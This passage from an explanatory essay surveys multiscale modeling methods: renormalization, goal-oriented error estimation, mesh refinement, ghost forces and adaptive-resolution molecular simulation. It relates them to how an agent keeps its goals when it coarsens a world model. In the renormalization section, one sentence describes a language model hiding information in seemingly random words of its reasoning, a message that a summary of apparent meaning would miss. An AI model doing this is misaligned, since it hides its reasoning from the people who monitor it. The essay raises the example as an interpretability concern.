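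The general result behind this is the decoupling theorem of Appelquist and Carazzone. As *Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026) summarizes it, heavy particles can affect low-energy physics only by changing the parameters of the light theory or by adding effects that shrink as powers of E/M, where E is the energy of the process and M is the mass of the heavy particles.

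*TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains that the theorem can fail if a particle gets its mass from the same coupling through which it acts on light particles. The mass is then M = gv, where g is the coupling and v is a constant. Since g/M is always 1/v, an effect proportional to g/M doesn't shrink as the particle gets heavier. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* gives the weak interaction as a prominent example, since a theory of that interaction can't simply omit the heavy top quark, the partner of the bottom quark.

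A small-scale effect can matter even if it only changes a parameter. For example, quantum corrections tie the mass of the Higgs boson to the heaviest masses in the theory, which physicists call the hierarchy problem. A modeler who leaves out a heavy particle may have to correct a parameter by far more than its final value.

### Who chooses the predictions?

In both the spin row and the scattering problem, the parameters change while the predictions stay fixed. An agent that moves to a coarser model should likewise recalculate the weight of each remaining variable in its utility function, because the old weight may now represent a different goal.

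Before matching two models, a physicist has to choose which predictions to preserve. Singh and Singh preserved the probabilities of the surviving spins, and Skiba preserved the scattering of light particles. An agent can use matching to carry over the value of a goal only if it can evaluate that goal in both models, at least in some test cases. The diamond maximizer can't, because it has no way to measure diamond in its nuclear model.

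Choosing the coarse variables is a separate problem, and it is harder than the spin row suggests. In a square grid, each spin has four neighbors, so summing over one spin gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)). This takes three values, depending on whether the neighbors split four to none, three to one, or two to two. No set of couplings between pairs can reproduce all three, so the coarse model also needs a term that involves four spins. Further steps add more terms, with increasingly long range. Dropping them by hand keeps the model simple but makes its predictions inexact, as Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

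*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) argues that no single rule for removing variables works for every system. Its method chooses the coarse variables by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each block of spins, it looks for the summary that carries the most information about everything beyond a surrounding buffer zone. Without the buffer, short-range detail would dominate the choice. In the row with K = 1, for example, a spin carries 0.26 bits of information about a spin two places away but only 0.009 bits about one eight places away.

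They prove that if the summary keeps all the information the block has about its distant surroundings, interactions in the coarse model reach no farther than those in the fine one. A perfect summary often does not exist, because the modeler usually fixes the number and type of coarse variables beforehand. They have no general proof for imperfect summaries, but in the Ising row, the unwanted long-range and many-spin terms shrank as the summary kept more information. Early versions of the search required a lot of computation. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) uses neural networks to estimate the information instead.

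This criterion favors whatever helps predict distant parts of the system. So do natural latents, the variables that capture what separate parts of the world have in common. The criterion can therefore discard what an agent values. For example, if every spin also had a small lamp that was on or off at random and affected nothing else, the lamps would carry no information about distant spins. The best summary would leave them out, even if the agent's only goal were to keep them lit.

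The *information bottleneck*, an older compression method, has the user choose explicitly what matters by naming a "relevance variable". It then compresses the data while keeping as much information about that variable as possible. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that someone must specify the variable in advance. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) gives the example of recorded speech and its written transcript. If the transcript is the relevance variable, a good compression keeps the words but need not keep the speaker's tone. The same paper proves that, for systems described by a field theory, the method can recover the variables physicists call relevant. An agent could use the utility itself as the relevance variable, if it can already compute the utility from the fine model.

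### Renormalization for neural networks

Several researchers want to use these methods to separate the details inside a neural network that affect its behavior from those that do not. The first obstacle is that nobody knows what "scale" should mean in a network. Spins have positions, but reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes. *Renormalization Redux*, a post proposing the idea to AI safety researchers, lists the network's width, its depth and some property of the data as candidates. It also describes promising experiments on handwritten digits, but says they probably won't carry over to richer tasks, because simple correlations between pixels are enough to learn the digits.

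*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) is purely mathematical. It sets up a correspondence between training a fully connected network and renormalizing its data, and proves that under this correspondence both processes extract the same large-scale features.

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) uses theory and simulation to study idealized networks close to the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics is simplest. Scale here means how easily a network learns each pattern in the data, and the method removes the hardest patterns first. In one simulation, a system trained on 500 examples made larger errors than a second system trained on 1,000. Adjusting two parameters of the first system according to the renormalization equations made its average errors on the patterns the two systems shared match those of the second.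 This is the same operation as replacing K = 1 by 0.66, though in a setting much simpler than a modern language model.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on trained networks. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 97 (as on a clock with 97 hours), and repeated this 30 times. Such networks first memorize their training examples and only later, quite suddenly, learn to answer new ones. To give the neurons positions, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair jointly affects the training error, then lined them up so that strongly coupled neurons were close together. They merged neighbors in pairs into 250 blocks and measured how two average couplings changed.

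From these changes they derived five exponents that describe how the network behaves near the sudden transition. Direct measurements of the exponents differed from the derived values by 1.2 to 9.7 percent. This agreement is notable because the two calculations use different data. The underlying order is weak, however, since the closest 2.5 percent of neuron pairs were only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5 percent. Both directions they measured were also relevant, meaning that deviations grew at each step, by factors of 1.57 and 1.62. The test therefore identified no detail that an interpreter of the network could safely ignore.

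Greenspan and colleagues aim to guarantee that changes confined to a network's irrelevant details cannot alter a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount. They propose building a toy model of how a network organizes information at different scales, then a general tool that extracts such a description from real systems. They leave both steps for future work and do not expect every part of the physics to carry over.

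Their method would require the user to specify which behavior to preserve and how much error to tolerate. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink at each step of coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behavior. Fine details of a network's output can matter in a similar way, as in their example of a language model that hides information in seemingly random words of its written reasoning. A summary that preserved only the text's apparent meaning would lose the hidden message.

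## How much does a coarse model distort the quantity one cares about?

Homogenization and effective field theory have built-in error estimates, but these rely on a small ratio, such as the width of a layer divided by the width of the wall. Without such a ratio, an engineer can solve a coarse model first and estimate its error afterwards. *Goal-oriented error estimation* does this for one quantity at a time. The engineer inserts the coarse solution into the base model's equations, which takes much less computation than solving them, and works out how much each violation of those equations affects the quantity.

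Becker and Rannacher originally developed the method in *A feed-back approach to error control in finite element methods* (1996) to decide where a mesh, the grid on which a computer solves equations, should be finer. In their later survey, *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001), they point out that a measure of overall error usually gives no useful bound on the quantity that matters physically. Rannacher's *Adaptive finite element methods for partial differential equations* (2003) uses the example of drag on a body in a viscous flow. Oden and Prudhomme then extended the reasoning from coarse meshes to coarse models. They studied *modeling error*, the difference between a quantity's value in the base model and its value in a coarser one.

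### The error formula

Suppose two blocks sit in a row between two walls. Three identical springs of stiffness 1 connect the first wall to the first block, the first block to the second, and the second block to the other wall. A force of 1 pushes the first block toward the second. If the blocks move by u₁ and u₂, the forces balance when

2u₁ − u₂ = 1
−u₁ + 2u₂ = 0.

These equations are the base model, and the quantity of interest is u₂. A coarse model treats the blocks as glued together. Only the two outer springs then resist the force, so the combined block moves by 0.5. To test this answer, the engineer has to turn it into a state of the base model, here (0.5, 0.5). This step goes in the opposite direction to an abstraction map and involves a choice, because many fine states can share one coarse state.

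The *residual* is the amount by which a coarse solution fails to satisfy the base model's equations at each place. With u₁ = u₂ = 0.5, the left side of each equation is 0.5, but the right sides are 1 and 0. The residual is therefore (0.5, −0.5), which is the unbalanced force on each block.

The *adjoint solution*, also called the dual solution, is a set of weights for how strongly an error at each place affects the quantity of interest. In this case, the weights are how far the second block moves when a unit force acts on the first block (1/3) or on the second (2/3). The engineer finds both at once by replacing the load (1, 0) with the quantity of interest, written as (0, 1):

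2p₁ − p₂ = 0
−p₁ + 2p₂ = 1.

Multiplying each residual by its weight and adding the results gives 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = −1/6. The coarse model's value for u₂ is 1/2, so the corrected value is 1/3, the exact value.

The same argument works for any linear problem. Write the base model as Au = f, the quantity of interest as Q(u) = q·u, and the coarse solution as u₀. The residual is r = f − Au₀, which equals A(u − u₀) because f = Au. The adjoint solution p satisfies Aᵀp = q, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Then

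Q(u) − Q(u₀) = q·(u − u₀) = (Aᵀp)·(u − u₀) = p·A(u − u₀) = p·r.

The last expression no longer contains the unknown solution u. The formula also holds however u₀ was obtained, whether from a homogenized model or by guessing.

One residual can have very different consequences for different goals:

| Quantity of interest | Adjoint solution | Value in coarse model | Estimated error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
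| Movement of first block | (2/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Movement of second block | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Average movement | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Change in length of middle spring | (−1/3, 1/3) | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The coarse model gets the average exactly right even though it violates both equations. It can't represent a change in the middle spring, because the glued blocks never move closer together. The formula still recovers the correct value, because both the residual and the quantity of interest belong to the base model. An agent that plans with a coarse model can therefore check a goal that the coarse model can't represent, if it still has the base model's equations and can state the goal in their terms.

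For nonlinear problems, the engineer replaces A and q by rates of change at the coarse solution. The formula then has a remainder whose lowest-order terms are quadratic in the error. For example, suppose the quantity of interest is u₂². Its rate of change at u₂ = 0.5 is 1, so the estimated error is again −1/6, or about −0.167. The true error is 1/9 − 1/4, or about −0.139. The two differ by (1/6)², or about 0.028.

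Oden and Prudhomme prove a second version of the formula that also uses the residual of the adjoint equations and leaves only cubic terms. They warn that it may be no more accurate in practice, because it contains further errors that the engineer has to estimate. One of their examples compares two models of a slowly moving fluid. The coarser model ignores the momentum that the fluid carries with it, so the residual is the missing term, evaluated for the coarse flow.

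### When the adjoint solution is also coarse

In a linear problem, finding the exact adjoint solution is as hard as solving the base model, so engineers approximate it. An approximation is often good enough, because the adjoint solution only supplies the weights in the error estimate. If every weight is 10 percent too large, an error of 5 percent is estimated as 5.5 percent.

However, the coarse model's own adjoint solution can be badly wrong. When the blocks are glued together, a force on either one moves the pair equally far, so both weights are 0.5. The two unbalanced forces are equal and opposite, so the estimated error is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0 instead of −1/6. An agent that checked its coarse model using only that model's sensitivities would miss this error.

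A coarse adjoint solution can also exaggerate the error. Suppose the earlier wall has a single cell, with two layers of conductivity 1 and then 9, and its faces are held at temperatures 1 and 0. The midpoint temperature is 0.1 in the layered wall and 0.5 in the uniform wall that replaces it. If the temperature fell evenly across the real layers, as it does in the coarse model, the heat flow would be 1 through the first layer and 9 through the second. At the midpoint, 8 more units of heat would leave than arrive, so the residual is −8. One unit of heat released at the midpoint of the layered wall raises the temperature there by 0.05, and multiplying this by the residual gives the correct error of −0.4. In the uniform wall, the same unit of heat raises the temperature by 0.139, so the estimated error is −1.11. Adding that to 0.5 would give a midpoint temperature of −0.61, which is colder than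 either face.

Several methods reduce this problem. Oden and colleagues compute the adjoint solution on a mesh finer than the coarse solution's but still much coarser than the base model. For time-dependent equations, *Splitting Schemes for ODEs with Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) estimates the error in the adjoint solution by comparing two ways of interpolating it.

For linear problems with symmetric equations, Oden and Vemaganti's *Estimation of Local Modeling Error and Goal-Oriented Adaptive Modeling of Heterogeneous Materials* derives upper and lower bounds on the true error. The part of the error that a coarse adjoint solution misses is a kind of product of two unknown errors, one in the coarse solution and one in the coarse adjoint solution. Any product ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², so it is enough to bound the sizes of the sum and difference of the two errors, which requires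 only the two coarse solutions and the true properties of the material. For the two-layer wall, these bounds put the error between −0.48 and −0.32, while the simple estimate from the same coarse adjoint solution was −1.11.

### The Goals algorithm

Because the estimate is a sum over places, it also shows where the coarse model does the most damage. The *Goals algorithm*, short for "Goal-Oriented Adaptive Local Solutions", uses this to decide where to restore fine detail:

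1. Solve the coarse model and its adjoint problem.
2. Estimate the error in the quantity of interest.
3. Stop if the estimate is within the tolerance set by the user.
4. Otherwise, switch to the base model in part of the system, starting with the region where the quantity of interest is located.
5. Solve the mixed model and estimate the error again. If it is still too large, add the regions that contribute most to the estimate, and repeat.

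The user chooses the tolerance, and the algorithm does not weigh extra accuracy against the extra computation it requires. FEniCS Project's *lecture 11 error control* (2013) presents software that automates the same kind of loop for meshes. The user supplies the equations, the quantity of interest and a tolerance, and the software returns a value whose error is meant to be within that tolerance.

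Oden and Prudhomme report a test on a layer of glass beads in epoxy, where the quantity of interest was the average stress on one bead. As the finely modeled region around the bead grew, the error fell from 17.0 percent to 9.05 percent and then to 2.1 percent, even though the rest of the material remained homogenized.

The fifth step can be carried out locally or globally. The local version solves only the refined region and keeps the coarse solution fixed along its edge. The global version solves the whole system again, with fine detail in the refined region and the coarse model elsewhere. Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues (2006), in *Multiscale Modeling of Physical Phenomena*, compared the two on a composite with randomly placed stiff cylinders, where the quantity of interest was the average strain in a small circle near the support. The coarse model was off by 73 percent. Three rounds of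 local refinement reduced the error only to 56 percent, while three rounds of global refinement reduced it to 13 percent. A coarse solution can therefore distort the result through its boundary values, even when the model inside the boundary is fully detailed.

The estimates in this test were more reliable than the coarse solution. They were too high by 22 percent for the original coarse model, 7 to 10 percent for the local version and 31 to 49 percent for the global one. The researchers observed that the estimates became less accurate as the error shrank.

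In problems that unfold over time, the adjoint solution is computed backward from the moment at which the quantity of interest is measured. Oden and colleagues simulated a wave spreading outward along a chain of atoms, modeling every atom in the middle and using a coarse model farther out. Their quantity of interest was the final displacement of a few atoms at the center. Errors far from the center late in the run did not affect it, because a disturbance there could not reach the center in time. Most of the error in it came from just outside the finely modeled region, which extended 0.35 units to each side. Extending the region to 0.5 effectively eliminated the error. However, they used the full fine model to compute this adjoint solution, and they describe finding reliable ones that need less computation as a major task.

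### Pressing a tip into aluminum

The best-known test of the Goals algorithm is a simulation of a hard, rectangular tip pressed into a thin aluminum crystal. The tip is 9.31 ångströms wide, only a few atoms across, and moves down in 30 small steps. The quantity of interest is the force on the tip, which rises at first as the crystal bends elastically, then drops when rows of atoms begin to slip past each other.

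A single layer of the crystal contains about 500,000 atoms. The coarse model comes from the *quasicontinuum method*, which calculates the movement of selected representative atoms and interpolates the positions of the rest. It computes energies only at the representative atoms, each of which represents a number of others. Where the crystal deforms almost evenly, the method calculates an atom's energy from the local deformation alone. Elsewhere, it uses the positions of the atom's actual neighbors. The boundary between these two treatments produces spurious "ghost forces", which the method has to correct.

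Oden and colleagues compared two rules for adding representative atoms. The standard rule adds them where the deformation changes sharply from place to place. The goal-oriented rule, which they ran with a tolerance of 5 percent, adds them where the residual weighted by the adjoint solution is largest. Because solving the full base model was impractical, they used a much finer quasicontinuum calculation with 40,554 atoms as the reference solution.

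| | Standard rule | Goal-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Representative atoms at step 27 | 1,629 | 3,452 |
| Start of slip | one step too early | same step as the reference |
| Error in the force | no tolerance set | within 5 percent, except at the third and final steps |

The goal-oriented rule matched the reference closely with less than a tenth as many atoms. But it used about twice as many atoms as the standard rule, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from placing them better. A fairer comparison would have given both rules about 3,450 atoms.

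The estimates were usually somewhat too high, which is safer than too low, but the researchers stress that they have no proof this will always happen. At the second step, the true error was almost zero and the estimate was far from it. The reference run stopped at step 27 for lack of computing power. In *Reliability of Atomistic-Continuum Modeling Simulations for Problems in Molecular Statics*, Prudhomme, Bauman and Oden describe the same test more briefly and also find the estimates reasonably accurate but too high.

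The crystal also shows how a coarse model can make its errors hard to detect. In the reference solution, the adjoint showed that the force on the tip depended on what happened along the slip plane. The mesh produced by the standard rule was too coarse there to show this dependence, so an estimate based on it would have given too little weight to the region that most needed detail.

### Bounds and stopping rules

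The simplest guaranteed bound on the error in the quantity of interest is the overall size of the error in the solution times that of the error in the adjoint solution. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) gives a version for meshes, which roughly doubles the computation needed to estimate the error. The bound doesn't show whether the computed value is too high or too low, and it is pessimistic because errors in different places may cancel in the quantity of interest but can't cancel in a product of overall sizes. Some problems lack the bounds on overall error that this product requires. *A variational multiscale approach to goal-oriented error estimation in finite element analysis* (2025) reports no suitable ones for substances that spread, react and drift with a current.

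In experiments reported in *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Zhang, 2026), the guaranteed error bound exceeded the true error by factors of up to several hundred. If the true error is 0.01 percent and the bound is 300 times as large, the bound is 3 percent. A computer set to refine until the bound falls below 1 percent would then keep refining a result that was already accurate enough.

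Zhang instead computes the quantity of interest twice from the same approximate solutions. In a heat problem, one calculation uses the temperature gradients and the other uses separately computed heat flows. The two results would agree if the solutions were exact. If the true value lies between them, the gap between them is one to two times the larger of the two errors. If both results are off in the same direction by nearly the same amount, the gap can be much smaller than either error. Zhang therefore uses the quantities that make up the guaranteed bound to decide where to refine and the gap to decide when to stop.

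Zhang's experiments concern mesh error. Weder and Buffa (2025), in *A Certified Goal-Oriented A Posteriori Defeaturing Error Estimator for Elliptic PDEs*, derive guaranteed bounds on the modeling error from one common simplification, removing small holes and notches from a part's shape. Even one such feature can increase the computation a simulation needs tenfold. Removing it leaves a mismatch only along the missing boundary, where the simplified solution does not meet the condition the real edge would impose. The bounds cover heat conduction, elastic solids and slow viscous flow, and include a constant that does not depend on the feature's size.

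These bounds apply only to linear quantities of interest that do not involve the removed feature or its boundary. They cover the average stress elsewhere in the part, for example, but not the stress at the edge of the removed hole. An agent would face the same restriction if it simplified away an object that its goal involves.

### What the method requires of a goal

The error formula relies on rates of change, so it fails for goals with thresholds. Suppose an alarm goes off if the second block moves by more than 0.4, and the quantity of interest is 1 if it goes off and 0 otherwise. The coarse model predicts a movement of 0.5, which would set off the alarm. A slightly different movement would still set it off, so the quantity's rate of change is zero and so is the estimated error. In reality the block moves by 1/3, so the alarm does not go off and the error is −1.

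The engineer can easily fix this by estimating the error in the movement and correcting 0.5 to 0.333 before comparing it with 0.4. A maximum over many places is harder to handle because its location may differ between the two models. Oden and Vemaganti replace the stress at a point with an average over a small region around that point, which makes the quantity smooth enough for their theory but can hide a narrow peak. A goal such as "no layer cracks" would require a separate adjoint solution for each layer that might crack.

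The method also requires a base model, but the model does not have to be solved. For composites, Oden and Vemaganti propose building one from X-ray scans of the actual material, and argue that detailed scans are needed only near the feature of interest. Abdulle and Nonnenmacher measure error against a homogenized equation whose coefficients are unknown. They estimate this error from the coarse solution and the heat flows in their small sampling domains. Oden and colleagues extend the error formula to base models whose parameters must be fitted to measurements.

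All of these estimates measure error relative to the base model, which may itself be inaccurate. If the base model of the crystal had the wrong forces between atoms, a coarse model could reproduce its prediction perfectly and still get the force on the tip wrong. Oden and colleagues acknowledge that their method always compares one imperfect model with another.

The hardest requirement for an agent to meet is that the quantity of interest have a value in the base model. The diamond maximizer's goal has none in the nuclear model, so the agent has nothing to put on the right-hand side of the adjoint equations and can't estimate how far its old atomic model distorts its goal. Engineers usually have the reverse problem, in that they can define a quantity in the fine model but need a counterpart in the coarse one. Oden and colleagues list finding such counterparts systematically as an open problem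 in their field.

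## How can a simulation change resolution without corrupting its results?

An error estimate can show where a simulation needs fine detail, but adding detail there creates a boundary between two models. Gas, forces or molecules must cross this boundary, and errors can arise there even if each model is accurate on its own side. Such errors occur in simulations of gases, crystals and liquids, and each kind of simulation needs a different correction.

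### Gas that disappears between two grids

In *adaptive mesh refinement*, a program covers the whole region with a coarse grid and lays finer grids over the places where the estimated error is large. *Local Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Shock Hydrodynamics* (Berger and Colella, 1989) developed a version for gases with shock waves, and many later programs follow it.

Each cell of a grid holds some gas. At every time step, the program calculates the flow through each face, subtracts it from the cell on one side and adds it to the cell on the other. Because the program uses the same number for both cells, the total can't change. But where a coarse cell borders fine ones, the program calculates the flow across the shared face more than once. In a two-dimensional grid with fine cells half as wide, two fine cells share the face, and each takes two time steps for every coarse one. The program therefore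 calculates one coarse flow and four fine flows, and the fine flows usually don't add up to the coarse one.

Suppose the coarse cell and the fine region next to it each hold 10 units of gas. According to the coarse calculation, 1.0 unit leaves the coarse cell. According to the fine one, 0.48 units enter the fine region in the first small step and 0.42 in the second, or 0.9 in total. The coarse cell then holds 9.0 units and the fine region 10.9, so 0.1 units have disappeared. Berger and Colella's *flux correction* restores them:

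1. When the program calculates the coarse flow, it also stores −1.0 for the shared face.
2. After each small step, it adds the fine flows to the stored number, which rises to −0.52 and then to −0.1.
3. It subtracts the result from the coarse cell, which now holds 9.0 + 0.1 = 9.1 units. The total is 20 again.

*A fully conservative discrete velocity Boltzmann solver with parallel adaptive mesh refinement* (2025) points out that giving the fine grid suitable values along its edge is not enough, because the flows computed on the coarse and fine grids may still differ there. Correcting the difference took about 0.3 percent of a typical run.

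The total can be correct even if the flow is wrong. The method uses the fine flow on the assumption that finer cells give more accurate answers. If the true flow were 0.95, the total would still be exactly 20, but each side would be off by 0.05.

The correction also protects only the quantities the programmer applies it to. *ERF* (2024), a weather model, applies it to a whole class of quantities that the wind carries. *GRACE* (2026), a program for simulating magnetized matter in strong gravity, replaces each coarse flow at a boundary with the average of four fine ones, but it needs a separate correction for the magnetic field, whose lines must not begin or end.

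Some recent programs prevent the mismatch instead of repairing it. *Shaderous* (2026), which runs in a web browser, recalculates the fine flows with the same data and arithmetic when it updates the coarse cell. This keeps mass, momentum and energy constant up to rounding, and the program doesn't need to store the flows.

Information also has to pass from the coarse grid to the fine one, which is harder than the reverse. *Conservative local grid refinement for the vectorial lattice Boltzmann method* (2026) shows this in a method that tracks populations of moving particles. A plain average is enough to convert fine values to coarse ones, with no tradeoff. In the other direction, the program has to divide one coarse value among several fine steps, and keeping the total correct competes with a second consistency condition.

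The boundary may also need to move during the run. Berger and Colella's program re-estimates the error at intervals and places new fine grids. A shock could leave the fine region between these updates, so they surround the region with a buffer, typically two cells wide.

### Forces in an undisturbed crystal

The ghost forces in the simulated aluminum crystal came from the boundary between two ways of calculating an atom's energy. Such forces can push atoms out of place even when nothing has disturbed the crystal.

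A row of evenly spaced atoms shows why. Suppose each atom interacts with its nearest neighbors and with the atoms two places away. Atoms numbered 0 and below belong to an atomic model, which splits each bond's energy equally between the two atoms it joins. Atoms numbered 1 and above belong to a continuum model, which uses only the distances to the nearest neighbors and assumes that the atoms two places away are twice as far. That assumption is exactly right in an evenly spaced row, so every atom has the correct energy.

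The forces are still wrong. Suppose each bond between atoms two places apart pulls on both ends with a force of 1. Atom −1 has such bonds with atoms −3 and 1. The bond with atom −3 counts in full, because both ends use the atomic model. The bond with atom 1 counts only half, because atom 1 calculates its own half from other distances. Atom −1 therefore feels a pull of 1 to the left and 0.5 to the right. The same calculation for the other atoms gives:

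| Atom | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net force (positive means to the right) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In a real row every net force would be zero, since each atom has the same neighbors on both sides. The four nonzero values are the ghost forces. A program that solves for equilibrium would shift the atoms until these forces vanished, distorting a crystal that should stay unchanged.

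Engineers look for such errors with the *patch test*. They deform the whole material uniformly and check that the boundary produces no forces. *Construction and sharp consistency estimates for atomistic/continuum coupling methods with general interfaces* (2011) divides the test into two conditions, requiring the combined model to give both the correct energy and the correct forces. In the row of atoms, the energy is correct but the forces are not, so checking the energy alone would miss the problem.

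The most direct remedy is to calculate the ghost forces in the undisturbed crystal and apply equal and opposite forces. These cancel the ghost forces exactly at the original spacing, but stretching the crystal changes the force in each bond, so the correction is no longer exact.

Another remedy is to stop splitting bonds between the models. *Consistent Energy-Based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling for Two-Body Potentials in One and Two Dimensions* (2010) removes ghost forces by choosing how each bond contributes to the two energies. In the row, assigning each bond entirely to one model or the other is enough. When the spacing is even, either model pulls equally on the bond's two ends, so the forces cancel. For more general forces between atoms, *Energy-Based Atomistic-to-Continuum Coupling Without Ghost Forces* (2013) gives the atoms near the boundary adjustable parameters, set so that the combined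 model passes both parts of the patch test.

A third approach drops the combined energy and calculates the force on each atom entirely from the model used on that atom's side of the boundary. According to *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009), this avoids ghost forces for a boundary of any shape. But atom 2 then exerts a force on atom 0 without atom 0 exerting one back, because the force on atom 2 comes only from its nearest neighbors. No single energy function can produce such one-sided forces.

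Passing the patch test is a minimum requirement. The test covers only uniform deformation, so a method can pass it and still be inaccurate where the deformation changes from place to place.

### Molecules that change their description

Atoms in a crystal mostly stay near their places, but the molecules of a liquid wander, so they may have to change description on the way. *Adaptive resolution simulation*, or AdResS, allows this. Delle Site, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resolution Simulation as a Grand Canonical Molecular Dynamics Scheme*, describe a box with three regions. In the atomic region, the simulation follows every atom. In the coarse region, each molecule behaves like a simple sphere. In the transition region between them, a weight w rises smoothly from 0 on the coarse side to 1 on the atomic side. The force between molecules a and b is

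F = wₐw_b F_atomic + (1 − wₐw_b) F_coarse.

For two molecules halfway across, both weights are 0.5, so the force between them is one quarter atomic and three quarters coarse. A thermostat adds or removes heat to keep the temperature constant.

In early tests, the liquid had the wrong density in the transition region. In *Coupling different levels of resolution in molecular simulations*, Poblete, Praprotnik and colleagues (2009) explain this by the *chemical potential*, the free energy needed to add one more molecule. If it varies across a liquid of even density, molecules drift toward the places where it is lower. They studied a liquid of four-atom molecules, using a coarse model tuned to have the same chemical potential as the atomic one. The density still varied in the transition region because a mixture of the two models had a different chemical potential from either.

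Their remedy is a *thermodynamic force*, which pushes molecules against the drift with a strength equal to the slope of the chemical potential. To calculate it, they simulated a series of uniform liquids, each with one fixed weight, and measured the chemical potential of each. Delle Site and colleagues report that this took too many extra simulations to be practical. Researchers now usually run a short simulation, measure the density, add a force that pushes molecules away from crowded places, and repeat until the density is even.

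In *Thermodynamic relations at the coupling boundary in adaptive resolution simulations*, Gholami, Höfling and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme version in which the coarse region contains points that do not interact at all. The switch is abrupt, so the simulation has to cap the huge forces that arise when two points enter the atomic region almost on top of each other. They used Lennard-Jones fluids, a standard model of simple substances such as argon, with 8,000 to 15,000 particles. The thermodynamic force kept the density within 2 percent of the correct value throughout the box. Without it, the density in the middle of the atomic region was 20 to 30 percent too high.

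The researchers had adjusted the force until the density error fell to 2 percent, so the correct density is not independent evidence that the method works. Measurements they had not tuned are more informative. In the densest fluid, the atomic region held an average of 2,024 particles, compared with 2,000 in the same part of a fully atomic simulation. The standard deviation of the particle count, which depends on how easily the fluid compresses, was 40.1, compared with 40.6. The typical distances between particles also matched.

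This agreement does not mean that the two models are similar, since points that do not interact are nothing like a dense fluid. Wang, Hartmann and colleagues (2013), in *Grand-canonical-like molecular-dynamics simulations by using an adaptive-resolution technique*, found something similar when they replaced the coarse model of water with spheres that only repel each other. The atomic region still had the correct density, and its molecules were arranged nearly correctly in pairs and in threes, because the correction in the transition region made up for the difference between the models.

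In the abrupt version, a particle near the switch has no interacting neighbors on one side. *Reframing the coupling force of adaptive resolution simulation* (Hille and Klein, 2026) shows that much of the thermodynamic force replaces the average pull of those missing neighbors. This part can be calculated beforehand from the density, the forces between particles and their typical distances. However, using it as a first guess saved only one round of adjustment in a procedure that took seven.

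Within about one particle diameter of the switch, other errors dominated. The density oscillated there, and neither further rounds nor finer measurements removed the oscillation. Farther in, at the edge of the atomic region, the results matched a fully atomic simulation in the particles' momentum, the fluctuations in how many crossed the edge, and the average force across it. But the fully atomic simulations generally ran faster than the complete AdResS ones, and Hille and Klein leave the study of computing speed to future work.

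### Keeping the forces balanced or the energy constant

In the AdResS formula, both molecules of a pair use the same product of weights, so the forces on them are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The disadvantage is that no energy function can produce these forces. *Hamiltonian adaptive resolution simulation for molecular liquids* (Potestio, Fritsch and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier proof of this.

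Suppose switching a molecule from the coarse model to the atomic one lowers its energy by 2 units as it enters the atomic region. By the time it leaves, its neighbors have moved, and switching back raises its energy by only 1. Its speed does not change to compensate at either switch, so each such round trip loses 1 unit of energy, which the thermostat has to replace.

Potestio and colleagues therefore proposed *H-AdResS*, which mixes the energies instead of the forces. (The H stands for Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's total energy.) A molecule with weight λ has the interaction energy

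λV_atomic + (1 − λ)V_coarse.

The force on it is minus the slope of the total energy. Because λ changes from place to place, this slope includes an extra term, the *drift force*:

−(V_atomic − V_coarse) × slope of λ.

If V_atomic is −10, V_coarse is −8 and λ rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, the drift force is 1 toward the atomic region. No equal and opposite force acts on another molecule, so H-AdResS violates Newton's third law in the transition region, but the total energy stays constant without a thermostat.

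Other ways of mixing the energies run into the same conflict. In a real liquid, moving every molecule slightly to the right leaves the interaction energy unchanged. In the simulation, the regions stay where they are, so some molecules get a more detailed description and others a less detailed one, and the total energy generally changes. The total force on the liquid is minus the rate at which the energy changes with distance moved, so the forces between molecules can't all cancel.

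H-AdResS can subtract the average drift force, but deviations from that average still act on individual molecules. *Advantages and challenges in coupling an ideal gas to atomistic models* (2014) describes this as restoring Newton's third law only on average. Because the two models usually have different pressures at the same density, the user must also choose whether the correction equalizes pressure or density, and accept a difference in the other.

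Potestio and colleagues tried both corrections with a coarse model whose pressure was deliberately too high. The correction for equal density evened out the density except for variations of about 3 percent in the transition region. With a well-matched coarse model, the density was within 1 percent in both main regions without any correction.

Adjusting the coarse model involves a similar trade-off. Delle Site and colleagues explain that a coarse model fitted to the typical distances between molecules has the right compressibility but the wrong pressure. Correcting the pressure spoils the compressibility. A model with few adjustable parameters can't match every property of a more detailed one.

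The better choice depends on the simulation's purpose. *ESPResSo++ 2.0* (2018), which offers both methods, recommends H-AdResS when Newton's third law has to hold exactly only in the atomic region. H-AdResS also works with statistical methods that need a well-defined energy. But according to *Adaptive Molecular Resolution Approach in Hamiltonian Form* (2016), its correction depends on the liquid's temperature and density, so a correction found under one set of conditions may not suit another.

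### What carries over to an agent

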